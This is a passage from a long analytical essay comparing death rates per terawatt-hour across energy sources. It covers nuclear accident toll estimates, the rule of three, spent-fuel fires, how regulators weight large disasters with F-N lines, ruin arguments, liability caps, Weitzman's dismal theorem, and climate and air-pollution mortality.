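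lifetime dose = 18 × (30.2 / ln 2) × (220/150) ≈ 1,150 microsieverts, or 1.15 mSv

For 750 million people, this comes to about 860,000 person-sieverts and 53,000 deaths. Kemp multiplies the deaths by 2.7 to include other isotopes and by 1.6 to include the rest of the world, which gives about 230,000. Assuming one major accident per 10,000 reactor-years, he gets 2.3 deaths per TWh, just below the rate for gas. If caesium gradually sinks into the soil and becomes less harmful, his estimate falls to 1.4.

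The estimate of 230,000 is probably too high. Kemp adds thyroid doses to whole-body doses as if they were equally dangerous. In the standard system, a dose to the thyroid counts for 4% as much as the same dose to the whole body. Correcting this would lower his total by about a quarter, to around 170,000.

A larger problem is that Kemp's method implies about 1.1 million deaths from Chernobyl, which released almost five times as much caesium as his typical accident. That is 18 times the estimate of 60,000 and four times Greenpeace's. Kemp argues that other researchers used too low a figure for the dose people receive from contaminated ground, and he points out that measurements near Fukushima support his own. But the ground dose alone can't explain an 18-fold gap, which he describes as a factor of four or five because he compares deaths from his smaller accident with other people's estimates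 for all of Chernobyl.

One of his assumptions, however, makes the death rate too low. He treats every reactor as producing a full gigawatt all year, or 8.76 TWh, but the actual average is 6.4 TWh. With that average, his 230,000 deaths would come to about 3.6 per TWh, slightly above gas. Applying the thyroid correction as well would lower the rate to about 2.7. Kemp concludes that nuclear power is "pretty safe", though much less safe than the usual chart suggests.

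### Testing the ranking against the record

If Chernobyl killed 60,000 people, the nuclear rate is 0.64 deaths per TWh, less than a quarter of the 2.8 for gas. This rate includes no low-dose deaths from Fukushima. Scaling Chernobyl's 60,000 deaths to the caesium released at Fukushima would add about 15,000 deaths, or 0.15 per TWh, but that is probably too pessimistic because of the winds.

Nuclear power would match gas in deaths per terawatt-hour at 273,000 deaths, which is almost exactly the sum of Greenpeace's estimate for Chernobyl and the deaths at Fukushima. Matching coal would take about 2.4 million deaths, nine times as many. Even Kemp's method, applied to both accidents at their full size, gives only about 1.4 million.

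Researchers calculate most deaths from coal and gas in much the same way as low-dose radiation deaths, by working from exposure levels, so being hypothetical isn't a good enough reason to leave the radiation deaths out. The evidence of harm is stronger for air pollution at the levels people actually breathe. That is a reason to treat the two differently, but not to give every low-dose radiation death a weight of zero, as the published nuclear rate does.

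For consistency, the fossil fuel rates need updating too. Newer pollution research implies higher global rates for coal, from 93 to 224 deaths per TWh. Nuclear accidents would have to have killed at least 9 million people to match coal at those rates.

The order of nuclear, wind and solar is much less stable. Without the evacuation deaths, nuclear power's rate is 0.004 deaths per TWh, well below solar's 0.02. If they are included, nuclear power's rate exceeds wind's 0.04 once Chernobyl's death toll is above about 1,600, and the World Health Organization estimates 4,000. Nuclear power can therefore have the lowest or the highest death rate of the three without any extreme assumption.

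### Allowing for an accident worse than any so far

The sums above cover only what has happened, and the industry may have been lucky. The rule of three estimates how high the rate of an event could be even though it has never occurred. If an event has probability p in each reactor-year, the chance of seeing none in n reactor-years is (1 − p)^n. This equals 5% when p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. At any higher rate, the chance of seeing no events would be below 5%.

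Reactors had run for up to about 15,000 reactor-years by the time of the Fukushima accident. Even if none of them had the accident in question, its rate could be as high as 1 in 5,000 per reactor-year. By January 2026 the total was 20,551 reactor-years, which lowers the limit to about 1 in 6,850. The table shows how much an accident that frequent would add to the nuclear death rate, assuming each reactor-year produces 6.4 TWh.

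| Deaths in the accident | Added deaths per TWh at 1 in 5,000 | At 1 in 6,850 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| 60,000 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| 100,000 | 3.1 | 2.3 |
| 1 million | 31 | 23 |

At the older limit, an accident that killed 10,000 people would add about ten times the published nuclear rate, and it would take about 90,000 deaths to reach the rate for gas. With the longer record, it would take about 124,000 deaths to reach the rate for gas and about 1.1 million to reach the rate for coal.

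These are upper limits, not forecasts. If the true rate were about 1 in 30,000 reactor-years, there would be an even chance of seeing no such accident in 20,551 reactor-years. At that rate, an accident would have to kill more than 500,000 people to bring nuclear power level with gas. The first row also applies only if Chernobyl killed fewer than 10,000 people. If Chernobyl killed 60,000, an unprecedented accident would have to kill more than that, and its contribution would be added to 0.64 deaths per terawatt-hour instead of 0.03. An accident that killed 100,000 people, at the current upper limit, would then bring the total to about 2.9, level with gas.

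So the record alone can't prove that nuclear power is safer than gas. The case also depends on evidence that accidents with 100,000 deaths are much rarer than one per 6,850 reactor-years, and that evidence comes mostly from engineering models. The models would have to be wrong by a factor of more than 10,000 for such accidents to be that common. An error that large seems very unlikely for the accidents the models cover, but they may omit others.

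### Fires in spent fuel

Fuel stays hot and radioactive for years after it leaves a reactor, so operators keep it in deep pools of water. A pool can hold more long-lived radioactive material than the reactor beside it. If a pool lost its water, the fuel could overheat and catch fire. Kemp cites an NRC assessment that such a fire at Fukushima could have been 100 times worse than the actual accident, or 25 times worse than Chernobyl. The two comparisons are consistent if they refer to the caesium released, since both give about 2,100 petabecquerels.

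If deaths rose in proportion to the release, and Chernobyl killed 60,000 people, a fire that large would kill 1.5 million. Such fires would cause as many deaths per terawatt-hour as gas if they happened once in 83,000 reactor-years, or about once every 200 years with the 415 reactors now operating. They would match coal if they happened about once every 23 years.

No such fire has ever happened, but even if they were frequent enough for nuclear power to match coal's death rate, there would be about a 12% chance of having seen none so far. The physical evidence makes a rate that high hard to believe. The pools have steel-lined concrete walls, typically more than a metre thick, and the water heats up slowly enough to give operators time to respond. Since Fukushima, many plants have added backup power, water supplies and instruments. Multiplying Chernobyl's toll by 25 also ignores the people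 who would leave the most contaminated areas, although moving millions of people out of a large city would also cause deaths.

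## Whether one large disaster is worse than the same deaths spread out

Whether 10,000 deaths in one accident are worse than 10,000 deaths in separate accidents is a question about values, so more accident data can't settle it. People could still disagree even if they all knew the true average death rate of every energy source, including deaths from accidents that haven't happened yet.

Giving deaths in one large disaster more weight than the same number spread out can change how energy sources rank. At the published rates, gas causes about 100 times as many deaths per TWh as nuclear power, so a death in a nuclear accident would have to count about 100 times as much as a death from air pollution for the two sources to rank equally. If Chernobyl killed 60,000 people, a weight of a little over 4 would be enough. For hydropower, the weight would be only about 2, because the Banqiao dam failure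 brings its death rate to nearly half that of gas.

### Harms that come with a disaster

If 10,000 people die in one town, the survivors may be left without a functioning town, whereas one death in each of 10,000 towns leaves their doctors, schools and employers in place. The Danish Environmental Protection Agency's *Acceptance criteria in Denmark and the EU* adds two practical reasons to fear large accidents more. They can overwhelm the emergency services, which lowers each victim's chance of survival, and they can kill so many people in a small community that it cannot cope.

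*The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988), a guide from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, divides the harm from a large accident into human, monetary and political. The monetary costs include abandoned land and the loss of the plant. The political harm includes the shock to public life, because a large accident raises questions about who was responsible in a way that scattered deaths do not.

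These are good reasons to think that disasters do more harm than their death tolls suggest. But most of them concern harms other than deaths, and multiplying the death toll is a poor way to count those. At Fukushima, counting the one known radiation death as 100 deaths would still barely reflect the loss of more than 160,000 people's homes. It makes more sense to count displaced people and abandoned land directly for every energy source.

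HSE considered putting a value on each kind of harm, multiplying that value by the harm's probability, and comparing the totals for nuclear power and fossil fuels. It concluded that there was no agreed way to value the harms, so it instead estimated the chance of an accident that kills a given number of people.

Some of the harm from a nuclear accident also lasts a long time. Caesium-137 takes about 100 years to decay to a tenth of its original amount, whereas the air around a coal plant improves soon after the plant closes. But deaths are irreversible in both cases, and the carbon dioxide from burning coal stays in the atmosphere for centuries.

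Another argument for treating disasters as worse is that they fall on people who get little in return. HSE gives the example of a dam, which endangers the people living near it while people further away share the benefits. This is unfair, but so is a factory that poisons one neighbour a year, so the unfairness doesn't depend on how many people die at once.

Regulators can deal with unfairness by limiting the risk to each individual. HSE's limit for any large industrial plant was a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of killing any given member of the public, with a benchmark of 1 in 100,000 for new nuclear stations. TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, an engineering textbook chapter, likewise distinguishes limits on individual risk, which protect people from bearing an unfair share, from limits on societal risk, which apply to accidents with many victims.

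### Accidents as signals, and dread

Paul Slovic, a psychologist who studies how people perceive risk, has argued that an accident can matter as a signal. People learn almost nothing new about cars from a car crash, but they may learn from a meltdown that engineers have misunderstood every reactor of the same kind.

A calculation shows why a strong reaction to a single disaster can be reasonable. Suppose reactors melt down either once in 10,000 reactor-years or once in 100,000, and both rates seem equally likely. The average is about 1 in 18,000 per reactor-year. If a reactor then melts down almost immediately, the odds become 10 to 1 in favour of the higher rate. The estimate rises to about 1 in 11,000, so people near every other reactor are probably in more danger than they thought.

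However, a signal changes the estimated probability of future deaths without making past deaths any worse. If the average death rate already includes everything the accident revealed, giving its victims extra weight counts that information twice.

When people take an accident as a signal of wider danger, their reaction also burdens society, as with the upgrades at other plants after Three Mile Island and the deaths from Japan's reactor shutdown after Fukushima. An analyst could reasonably count these burdens as consequences of the accidents, but a government can also reduce them by reacting more carefully.

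Dread is harder to assess. HSE's *Valuation of health and safety benefits* cites studies going back to 1981, including one by Slovic and two colleagues, which found that people fear some causes of death much more than others. HSE's nuclear guide suggests that people especially fear radiation because they can't feel it, many don't understand it, and it can cause cancer and harm unborn children.

Pacific Standard's *A Majority of Americans Oppose Nuclear Power* reports on a study in which people supported nuclear power more when they saw only its calculated risk and didn't know which energy source the figures described. People may be averse to the word "nuclear" more than to large accidents, and if so, their aversion would be a bad basis for weighting deaths. But people may also doubt the figures once they know the figures are for nuclear power. Some doubt is reasonable, given how often large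 nuclear losses have exceeded the engineers' predictions.

Fear is unpleasant in itself, so a government has a reason to spend some money on reducing it, whether or not an accident ever happens. Better information might reduce fear more cheaply than closing a power plant.

### The case for counting every death equally

A person who drowns in a flood that kills many others loses as much as a person who drowns alone. For someone choosing where to live, a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying is equally bad whether or not the neighbours would die at the same time. If every resident of a town would choose the energy source with the lower risk of death, it is hard to see why the town's government should choose the other one for them.

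Concentrated deaths can leave fewer people bereaved. Suppose an island has two inhabitants, a married couple. Under one policy, there is a 50% chance that both die; otherwise both live. Under another, exactly one of them dies, chosen by a coin toss. Each policy kills one person on average and gives each spouse the same risk, but many couples would prefer the first because neither would have to live without the other. Someone with a strong aversion to multiple deaths would have to choose the second.

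The most practical objection is that giving extra weight to disasters leads to more deaths. Suppose a government can spend its money either on preventing 10 deaths from air pollution or on strengthening a dam, which would prevent 2 deaths on average. If it counts each death in a disaster as 10 deaths, it will strengthen the dam, and on average 8 more people will die than if it had reduced the pollution. The Health Council of the Netherlands' *Risk is more than just a number* (1996) makes the general point that resources spent on reducing one risk can't be used for anything else, and that giving up those other uses can carry risks too.

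People pay more for insurance than they expect to get back because they want to avoid a very large loss. This is a weak argument for giving deaths in one large disaster more weight than the same deaths spread out, because insurance moves money from years when people have plenty to years when they badly need it, and nobody can move lives in that way. The comparison works better for losses that grow faster than the number of deaths, such as the collapse of local services. These losses can be substantial when an accident destroys a whole town.

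### How regulators write aversion into a limit line

Some regulators turn their view of disasters into a straight line on an F-N curve, the graph of how often accidents kill N or more people. A plant passes if its curve stays below the line:

F(n) ≤ C / n^a

C is the highest tolerable frequency of accidents that kill at least one person, and −a is the slope of the line on logarithmic axes.

A line with a slope of −1 allows accidents with 100 deaths to happen a tenth as often as accidents with 10. The expected number of deaths is the same for both sizes of accident, so TU Delft calls this line risk neutral. A slope of −2 allows accidents with 100 deaths only a hundredth as often, which reflects an aversion to disasters.

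Britain and Hong Kong have used a slope of −1 for chemical hazards, while the Netherlands and Flanders use −2. According to the Danish Environmental Protection Agency, accidents with 10 or more deaths must be rarer than once in 100,000 years at a Dutch site and once in 10,000 years at a Flemish one. France uses a grid of frequency and severity classes, and the slope of the prohibited zone's boundary steepens from −1 to −2 for the worst accidents.

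The next table compares the Dutch line with a line of slope −1 that starts from the same limit for 10 deaths.

| Deaths in the accident | Highest tolerable frequency, slope −1 | Highest tolerable frequency, slope −2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | Once in 100,000 years | Once in 100,000 years |
| 100 or more | Once in 1 million years | Once in 10 million years |
| 1,000 or more | Once in 10 million years | Once in 1 billion years |
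| 10,000 or more | Once in 100 million years | Once in 100 billion years |

The Dutch wrote their line for chemical plants and fuel stations, and no reactor could meet it if later cancer deaths counted. Even if an accident causing 100,000 later cancer deaths had a frequency of only 1 in 100 million per reactor-year, that would be 10 times what the line with slope −1 allows and 100,000 times what the Dutch line allows.

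A slope of −2 also implies a very strong aversion to large accidents. It counts n deaths in one accident as n² separate deaths, so 10,000 deaths at once count as 100 million. The Danish agency found no specific argument for a slope of −2, because nobody can quantify the reasons for aversion. It suggests that a slope of −1 would suit accidents with up to about 3 to 5 deaths, which emergency services can handle, and that a steeper slope might suit accidents with more than 500 to 1,000 deaths.

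The next table shows how such weights would affect the ranking of energy sources. It counts an accident with n deaths as n^a deaths and each air pollution death as one. It leaves out mining and other accidents in the fossil fuel industries, so coal stays at about 24.6 deaths per TWh and gas at 2.8.

| a | Nuclear, published tolls | Nuclear, 60,000 deaths at Chernobyl | Hydropower, Banqiao alone |
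|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.64 | 1.2 |
| 1.2 | 0.13 | 5.7 | 14 |
| 1.5 | 1.2 | 150 | 510 |
| 2 | 57 | 37,000 | 210,000 |

If a is 2, nuclear power looks worse than coal even with the published tolls. If a is 1.2, nuclear power looks better or worse than gas depending on Chernobyl's toll. Hydropower does worst of all, so anyone who opposes nuclear power out of aversion to disasters should oppose large dams above towns even more.

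Giving deaths extra weight because they came from one disaster is hardest to justify in the column with 60,000 deaths. Nearly all of those deaths would be cancers spread over decades and a whole continent, so they would not overwhelm a hospital or empty a town. Apart from their cause, they resemble deaths from air pollution. Most of Banqiao's victims, by contrast, died together within a short time.

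Regulators can give extra weight to large disasters without setting a numerical limit. British law requires the owners of hazardous sites to make safety improvements unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. HSE's *COMAH Safety Reports*, its guidance for major chemical sites, tells inspectors to consider the possibility of many deaths at once when they judge whether a cost is grossly disproportionate. In effect, owners must spend more to prevent a death in a disaster than to prevent one in a smaller accident.

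A Dutch committee on flood defences proposed another rule, which adds three times the standard deviation of yearly deaths to the expected number. A hazard that kills one person once in 100 years and a hazard that kills 100 people once in 10,000 years both average 0.01 deaths a year, but the first scores about 0.3 and the second about 3. If deaths follow a Pareto distribution with an α of 2 or less, the standard deviation is infinite unless the analyst sets a maximum possible toll, and the score then depends on that maximum.

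### Why limit lines can give inconsistent answers

Evans and Verlander (1997), in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN-Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?*, argued that limit lines can lead to unreasonable and inconsistent decisions. A regulator using such a line judges a plant only by the point where its curve comes closest to the limit, or exceeds it by the most.

Even with a slope of −1, two plants that both just meet the limit can have very different expected deaths. Høj, in *F-N Criterion lines*, notes that a single type of accident carries the same expected harm wherever it sits on such a line. But a plant can have many types of accident. Suppose plant A has only one, which kills 1,000 people and occurs as often as the limit allows. Plant B's curve follows the line all the way from 1 death to 1,000. Both just pass, but B's expected deaths are about 7.5 times A's (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 +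 … + 1/1,000).

Evans and Høj (2023), in *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander*, use two systems and a limit of 1/n accidents per year to show the inconsistency. The first has an accident every 10 years that kills 10 people, and the second has one every 100 years that kills 100. Each is exactly at the limit, so a consistent rule should find the two together exactly at the limit for a pair, which is 2/n.

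Together, the two systems have 0.11 accidents a year with at least 10 deaths, and the limit for the pair is 0.2. For accidents with at least 100 deaths, the figure is 0.01 a year and the limit is 0.02. The pair reaches only 55% of its limit, so both systems could become 1.8 times as dangerous before the pair failed. If the regulator kept the original limit of 1/n for the pair, the pair would fail, because 0.11 is above 0.1. Whether the systems pass would then depend on whether the regulator treats them as one site or two.

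A partial reply is that regulators don't have to apply the line mechanically. According to TU Delft, Dutch authorities use it as a reference and must justify the risk at any site they approve, whether or not it exceeds the line. Using judgement lets regulators catch absurd cases, but it makes their decisions less predictable.

Regulators could also start with a national limit and divide it among sites. With about 1,000 sites, the Dutch flood committee's formula gives each site a C of 0.001, the same as in the Dutch line for chemical plants. The limit for one site might come from such a division, but a company could still gain a second allowance by splitting its site in two.

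Evans and Verlander propose adding up the expected harm from every possible accident and choosing the option with the lowest total. This removes the inconsistency without requiring every death to count the same. Someone who thinks that 100 deaths at once are as bad as 250 separate deaths can count them as 250 in the sum. The objection is therefore to using the line to make decisions, not to the moral case for aversion.

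Value at risk, a measure used in finance, has a similar flaw, because the figure for a combination can exceed the sum of the figures for its parts. Suppose two energy sources each have an independent 4% chance per year of an accident that kills 100 people. The 95% value at risk is zero for each, because the chance of any deaths is below 5%. For the two together, the chance of at least one accident is nearly 8%, so the value at risk is 100 deaths. Spada and colleagues prefer measures such as expected shortfall partly because they don't have this flaw. In this example, the expected shortfall is 80 deaths for each source and about 103 for both together.

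### Ruin

An average is useful when good years can offset bad ones, which requires that somebody survives the bad years. In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) treat outcomes that allow no recovery as a separate problem, which they call ruin. For example, a gambler who loses everything can't make later bets, however favourable they are.

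If the chance of ruin is 1 in 10,000 each year, it reaches 63% over 10,000 years and more than 99% over 50,000 years. Taleb and colleagues conclude that people should treat any genuine risk of total ruin as if it were inevitable. They also argue that ruin for humanity would be an infinite harm, so no finite benefit can justify even a small chance of it. In such cases they would put the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity.

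The claim that ruin is inevitable depends on the risk staying about the same. If the annual risk starts at 1 in 10,000 and falls by 1% every year, the total chance of ruin never exceeds 1%. Treating ruin as an infinite loss also makes it hard to compare two options, because both may carry some tiny chance of ruin, and then the argument gives no basis for choosing between them. Taleb and colleagues avoid this problem by treating some risks as practically zero and reserving their principle for harm that can spread across the whole world.

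They do not think small amounts of nuclear power meet that condition. They consider ordinary cost-benefit analysis appropriate because the risks have been studied extensively and the harm from an accident is local. In their framework, fat-tailed but local risks call for rigorous risk management, not a ban.

They would, however, invoke the precautionary principle for nuclear power "in large quantities" because of unseen risks. They don't say how much is too much, beyond requiring that the threats stay local. They also worry about waste that remains hazardous for hundreds of thousands of years. Building more reactors would certainly lead to more accidents, but even a thousand local accidents would not amount to a global one unless something connected them. To show that a large nuclear industry threatens the world, a critic would need to identify that connection.

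Whether an accident counts as ruin also depends on who bears it:

- **The world.** Even a spent fuel fire that killed 1.5 million people would kill only about 0.02% of the world's population. That would be a terrible disaster, but humanity would recover from it.
- **A country.** Fukushima cost about 3% of Japan's annual economic output at the time. An accident that emptied Tokyo might cost $10 trillion, or more than two years of output, and Japan might still recover. A small country could be in more danger. Armenia's only nuclear plant is about 35 km from Yerevan, where more than a third of its people live.
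- **A town or region.** Ruin has already happened at this scale. The nearly 50,000 residents of Pripyat, the town beside the Chernobyl plant, left in 1986 and never moved back. Dam failures can also destroy whole towns.

A country with 100 nuclear towns, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of being lost, would lose about one per century and could plan for it. The people in any one town can't plan around that average, because they will either lose their town or keep it. This supports strict limits on the risk to each town and generous compensation, but it doesn't show that the country should prefer coal, because coal also kills people in towns.

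For the world as a whole, the ruin argument probably counts more against fossil fuels, because climate change affects the whole planet at once. Deaths per TWh leaves out climate change. Taleb and colleagues write that doubts about climate models should make people more cautious, because greater uncertainty makes extreme outcomes more likely.

### Liability caps

An accident that a country could absorb can still bankrupt an insurer. In the United States, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 deals with this by limiting what nuclear operators must pay. Each site carries about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all large American reactors contribute up to about $158 million per reactor. Together these provide roughly $16 billion, and Congress would have to decide how to pay for any costs above that. In 2024 it extended the Act to 2065.

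Critics see the cap as proof that nobody can insure against the most extreme losses. Fukushima cost about ten times as much as the American system would provide. Hofert and Wüthrich found that no insurer could offer unlimited cover for a finite premium, which supports the critics, at least if the mean loss really is infinite.

Defenders reply that governments back insurance against many risks that are too concentrated for private insurers, as the US government does for floods and terrorism. One enormous claim can bankrupt an insurer even when the average claim is small and well understood, so an insurer's refusal to offer unlimited cover doesn't prove that the average is high. Removing a cap on liability may also change little, because a company can't pay more than it owns. Japanese law set no limit on the liability of Fukushima's operator, but the government still had to rescue the company.

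The next table shows estimates of how much of the expected loss the cap leaves to victims and taxpayers. The estimates use the earlier assumptions of one accident a year worldwide, a minimum loss of $20 million and an α of 0.55, and apply the $16 billion limit to every accident.

| Largest possible loss | Share of expected losses above $16 billion | Value per kilowatt-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Same as Fukushima ($166 billion) | 45% | 0.04 cents |
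| 10 times Fukushima | 79% | 0.2 cents |
| 100 times Fukushima | 92% | 0.6 cents |

These figures are rough, partly because they include damage to the plant itself, which liability insurance doesn't cover. They suggest that most of the expected loss may well lie above the cap, as critics suspect, but that the implied subsidy is below the 1.7 cents per kilowatt-hour that deaths from gas would cost at $6 million each. Owners of gas and coal plants generally don't compensate the people killed by their ordinary pollution, so they receive a similar subsidy without a legal cap on their liability.

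## Rare catastrophes that accident records leave out

Deaths per TWh leaves out climate change, which could be catastrophic, as well as attacks on power plants and the spread of nuclear weapons. Someone who raises nuclear power's death rate to allow for a disaster that hasn't happened yet should make the same allowance for coal, gas and hydropower.

### Weitzman's dismal theorem

The best-known argument that climate change has a fat tail comes from the Harvard economist Martin Weitzman. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, proved what he called the dismal theorem. The argument has four steps:

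1. Nobody knows the climate sensitivity, which is the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. Scientists have to estimate it from a limited number of studies.
2. They also have to estimate how widely the possible values are spread. Averaging over bell curves of every plausible width produces a distribution with a Pareto tail. More data make the tail thinner but never remove it.
3. A lost dollar hurts more when people are already poor. If each degree of warming cuts consumption by a constant percentage, the value of an extra dollar grows exponentially with warming.
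4. The probability of extreme warming therefore falls more slowly than the value of a dollar rises, so the expected value of an extra dollar in the future has no upper limit.

The table illustrates the last step. It assumes a 5% chance of more than 10°C of warming, a tail exponent of 4, and a tenfold increase in the value of an extra dollar for every 10°C of warming.

| Warming | Chance of exceeding it | Value of an extra dollar | Chance × value |
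|---|---|---|---|
| 10°C | 5% | 10 | 0.5 |
| 20°C | 0.3% | 100 | 0.3 |
| 40°C | 0.02% | 10,000 | 2 |
| 80°C | 0.001% | 100 million | 1,200 |

An economist who stopped at 20°C would conclude that the tail hardly matters, because the last column is still falling at that point.

Warming of 80°C is absurd, and Weitzman agreed that a usable model needs a limit. He set a minimum for consumption, based on how much people would pay to avoid the end of civilisation, and illustrated it with values of 1% and 0.1% of today's consumption. With the degree of risk aversion he used, an extra dollar would be worth 10,000 times as much as it is today if consumption fell to 1%, and a million times as much if it fell to 0.1%. The result is finite, but it depends on a number that nobody knows, much as the mean cost of a nuclear accident depends on the assumed worst case.

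Weitzman's guess was a 5% chance of more than 10°C of warming within about two centuries and a 1% chance of more than 20°C. He started with 22 studies of climate sensitivity, whose upper 5% levels averaged 7°C. He then allowed for greenhouse gases that warming itself would release, for example from thawing permafrost, using the formula

warming = 1.2 / (1 − g)

where g is the strength of the feedbacks. A g of 0.83 gives about 7°C. Adding 0.067 for the extra gases raises the warming to about 11.5°C, because the formula becomes very sensitive as g approaches 1. Weitzman called his probabilities "unbelievably crude ballpark estimates".

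### Nordhaus's objections and the replies

William Nordhaus, a Yale economist who developed a widely used model of climate and the economy, thought the theorem's implications were too extreme. *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (Nordhaus 2010) gives the example of an asteroid that society could deflect for $10 trillion. Under Weitzman's assumptions, society should pay even if the chance of a collision were 1 in 10 to the power of a million, but real societies accept tiny risks when removing them would be ruinously expensive.

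Nordhaus also challenged the probabilities of high climate sensitivity, arguing that averaging the upper 5% levels of separate studies gives weak studies too much influence. In his example, averaging the results from a sample of 10 and a sample of 10,000 gives an answer about 18 times too high. He used 400,000 years of Antarctic ice core data to argue that climate sensitivity can't be much above 11°C, and suggested cutting off the distribution at about 12°C.

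Finally, he pointed out that a fat tail alone does not make the expected value infinite. In his simplified version, relative risk aversion, which measures how quickly the value of a dollar rises as people get poorer, must also exceed the tail exponent by more than 1. He looked at falls in output per person in 188 countries from 1950 to 2007 and found an exponent of roughly 4, or 2.4 for the very worst falls. Even with the lower exponent, risk aversion would have to be above 3.4, and Weitzman used 2.

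The asteroid example is a good reason to reject infinite losses, but the other two objections are less reassuring. A cutoff at 12°C still allows warming of 10°C, which Weitzman thought would destroy the planet as we know it. National economic disasters are a poor guide to a global one, because countries in crisis could usually trade with countries that were doing better. Weitzman (2011) wrote that he was far more committed to his basic ideas than to their technical details.

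Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, reviewed the debate. Some critics had argued that even if the first dollar saved for the future is infinitely valuable, the best total amount to save is finite. Millner replies that this assumes people can transfer wealth to the future with certainty, which no climate policy can guarantee, because carbon dioxide stays in the air for so long. In his extended version, the expected loss is finite only if

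g > 1 + γ(η − 1)

Here g measures how quickly the probability of extreme warming falls, γ measures how steeply damage rises with temperature, and η is relative risk aversion. If g is 2, η has to be below 1.5 with Nordhaus's γ of 2, and below 1.15 with a steeper damage estimate from Weitzman.

Millner thinks the objection to infinite losses succeeds. Other reasonable ways of valuing consumption give finite answers that depend much less on the tail. The dispute is then about how much society should pay to avoid a small chance of catastrophe, which climate science can't settle.

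The theorem's infinite result does not apply to a comparison of deaths, because no catastrophe can kill more people than are alive, but the chance of extreme warming still matters.

### The current chance of extreme warming

Emissions now look less likely to reach the highest levels that scientists once considered. The UN Environment Programme expects 2.8°C of warming by 2100 under current policies and 2.6°C if countries keep their pledges, according to Deccan Chronicle's *UN Warns World on Track for 2.6°C Warming Despite Climate Pledges* (2026). In *High radiative forcing climate scenario relevance analyzed with a ten-million-member ensemble*, Sarofim, Smith and colleagues give a median estimate of 5.1 watts per square metre for the extra energy that greenhouse gases and other pollutants will trap in 2100, with about a 0.5% chance of more than 8.5.

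The climate's response is harder to bound. A median of 5.1 watts is about 1.3 times the effect of doubling carbon dioxide, so a climate sensitivity of 6°C would eventually mean nearly 8°C of warming without any unusual growth in emissions. *Finite-Response Complementarity in Fluctuation Constraints on Climate Sensitivity* (2026) gives a 66% range of 2.17 to 3.83°C for sensitivity. That range doesn't determine the tail, so the next table fits two distributions to it. One uses a bell curve for sensitivity itself, and the other uses a bell curve for the feedback strength g, an approach Weitzman cites from a 2007 paper by Roe and Baker.

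| Climate sensitivity above | Bell curve for sensitivity | Bell curve for feedbacks |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5°C | 4% | 9% |
| 6°C | 0.03% | 3% |
| 10°C | practically zero | 0.6% |

Both columns fit the same 66% range, but their probabilities of a climate sensitivity above 6°C differ a hundredfold. The second column probably overstates the chance of very high sensitivities, because it leaves out evidence about past climates, such as Nordhaus's ice cores.

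Waiting for more data may not help much. *Learning Climate Sensitivity from Future Observations, Fast and Slow* (2025) used simulated observations to test how quickly scientists could learn the true climate sensitivity. If it was low, they could determine it by the end of the century, but if it was high, 80 more years of data were not enough. This supports Weitzman's second step, at least for high sensitivities, which matter most.

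### Deaths per tonne of carbon dioxide

Climate change is also expected to kill people even without a catastrophe. In 2021 Daniel Bressler of Columbia University added deaths from heat and cold to Nordhaus's model and calculated a "mortality cost of carbon", the number of deaths that one more tonne of carbon dioxide causes by 2100. His central estimate is one death for every 4,434 tonnes emitted in 2020, which is the lifetime emissions of 3.5 Americans, according to Columbia's climate news site, State of the Planet.

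Generating a terawatt-hour of electricity from coal emits roughly a million tonnes of carbon dioxide, and gas emits about half as much. At Bressler's rate, that is about 226 deaths per TWh for coal and 113 for gas. The published rates are 24.6 for coal and 2.8 for gas, so climate deaths would outnumber all the deaths in those rates.

The estimate is very uncertain. The abstract, which Earth Notes' *General Bibliography* reprints, gives a range for coal equivalent to from 678 deaths to 171 lives saved per TWh. The range includes lives saved because warming also prevents deaths from cold.

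The central figure may also be too high for today's world. Scientific American's *Act on Climate Emergency Now to Prevent Millions of Deaths, Study Shows* explains that it assumes emissions keep growing. On that path, warming passes 2.1°C by 2050. Each extra tonne should do less harm in a cooler world, and richer countries may also adapt, for instance with more air conditioning. But Bressler counted only deaths from temperature up to 2100, so his figure leaves out floods, famines and wars. Even a tenth of the central estimate would add 11 deaths per TWh to gas, four times its published rate.

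Low-carbon sources also emit some carbon dioxide, mostly during construction and mining. Coal emits more than a hundred times as much as nuclear power, so Bressler's rate implies up to about 2 deaths per TWh for nuclear, far more than the published rate of 0.03. If Bressler's estimate is even roughly right, the emissions from building a low-carbon plant may cause more deaths than its accidents.

### How well anyone knows the toll from air pollution

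Air pollution kills people at a steady rate, but that rate may be badly measured. Our World in Data compared two totals and estimated that fossil fuels could be 4 to 9 times as deadly as their published death rates indicate.

Multiplying the published death rates for coal, oil and gas by the electricity each produced in 2021 gives 280,000 deaths a year. More recent studies estimate that pollution from all fossil fuel use kills 3.6 million or 8.7 million people a year. Hannah Ritchie attributes a little under a third of those deaths, or 1.1 to 2.55 million, to electricity. Those totals are about 4 and 9 times the 280,000, and increasing coal's published rate by the same factors gives 93 to 224 deaths per TWh.

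Part of the gap arises because the published rates describe Europe's relatively clean plants. In countries such as China, plants also tend to be closer to cities, so the same smoke reaches more people. The rest comes from newer estimates of how deadly a given amount of pollution is. Researchers calculate

deaths from pollution = all deaths × (RR − 1) / RR

where RR, the relative risk, compares the death rate of people who breathe the pollution with that of similar people who don't. In a city with 10,000 deaths a year, an RR of 1.06 implies 566 deaths from pollution, and an RR of 1.12 implies 1,071. Studies have to separate a difference that small from the effects of smoking, income and age, and a modest revision can double the toll without any change in the air.

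Ritchie's range is rough. It applies the same factor to every fuel, which would raise gas to between 11 and 25 deaths per TWh. Gas plants emit far fewer particles than coal plants, so there is no strong reason to expect the same error for both.

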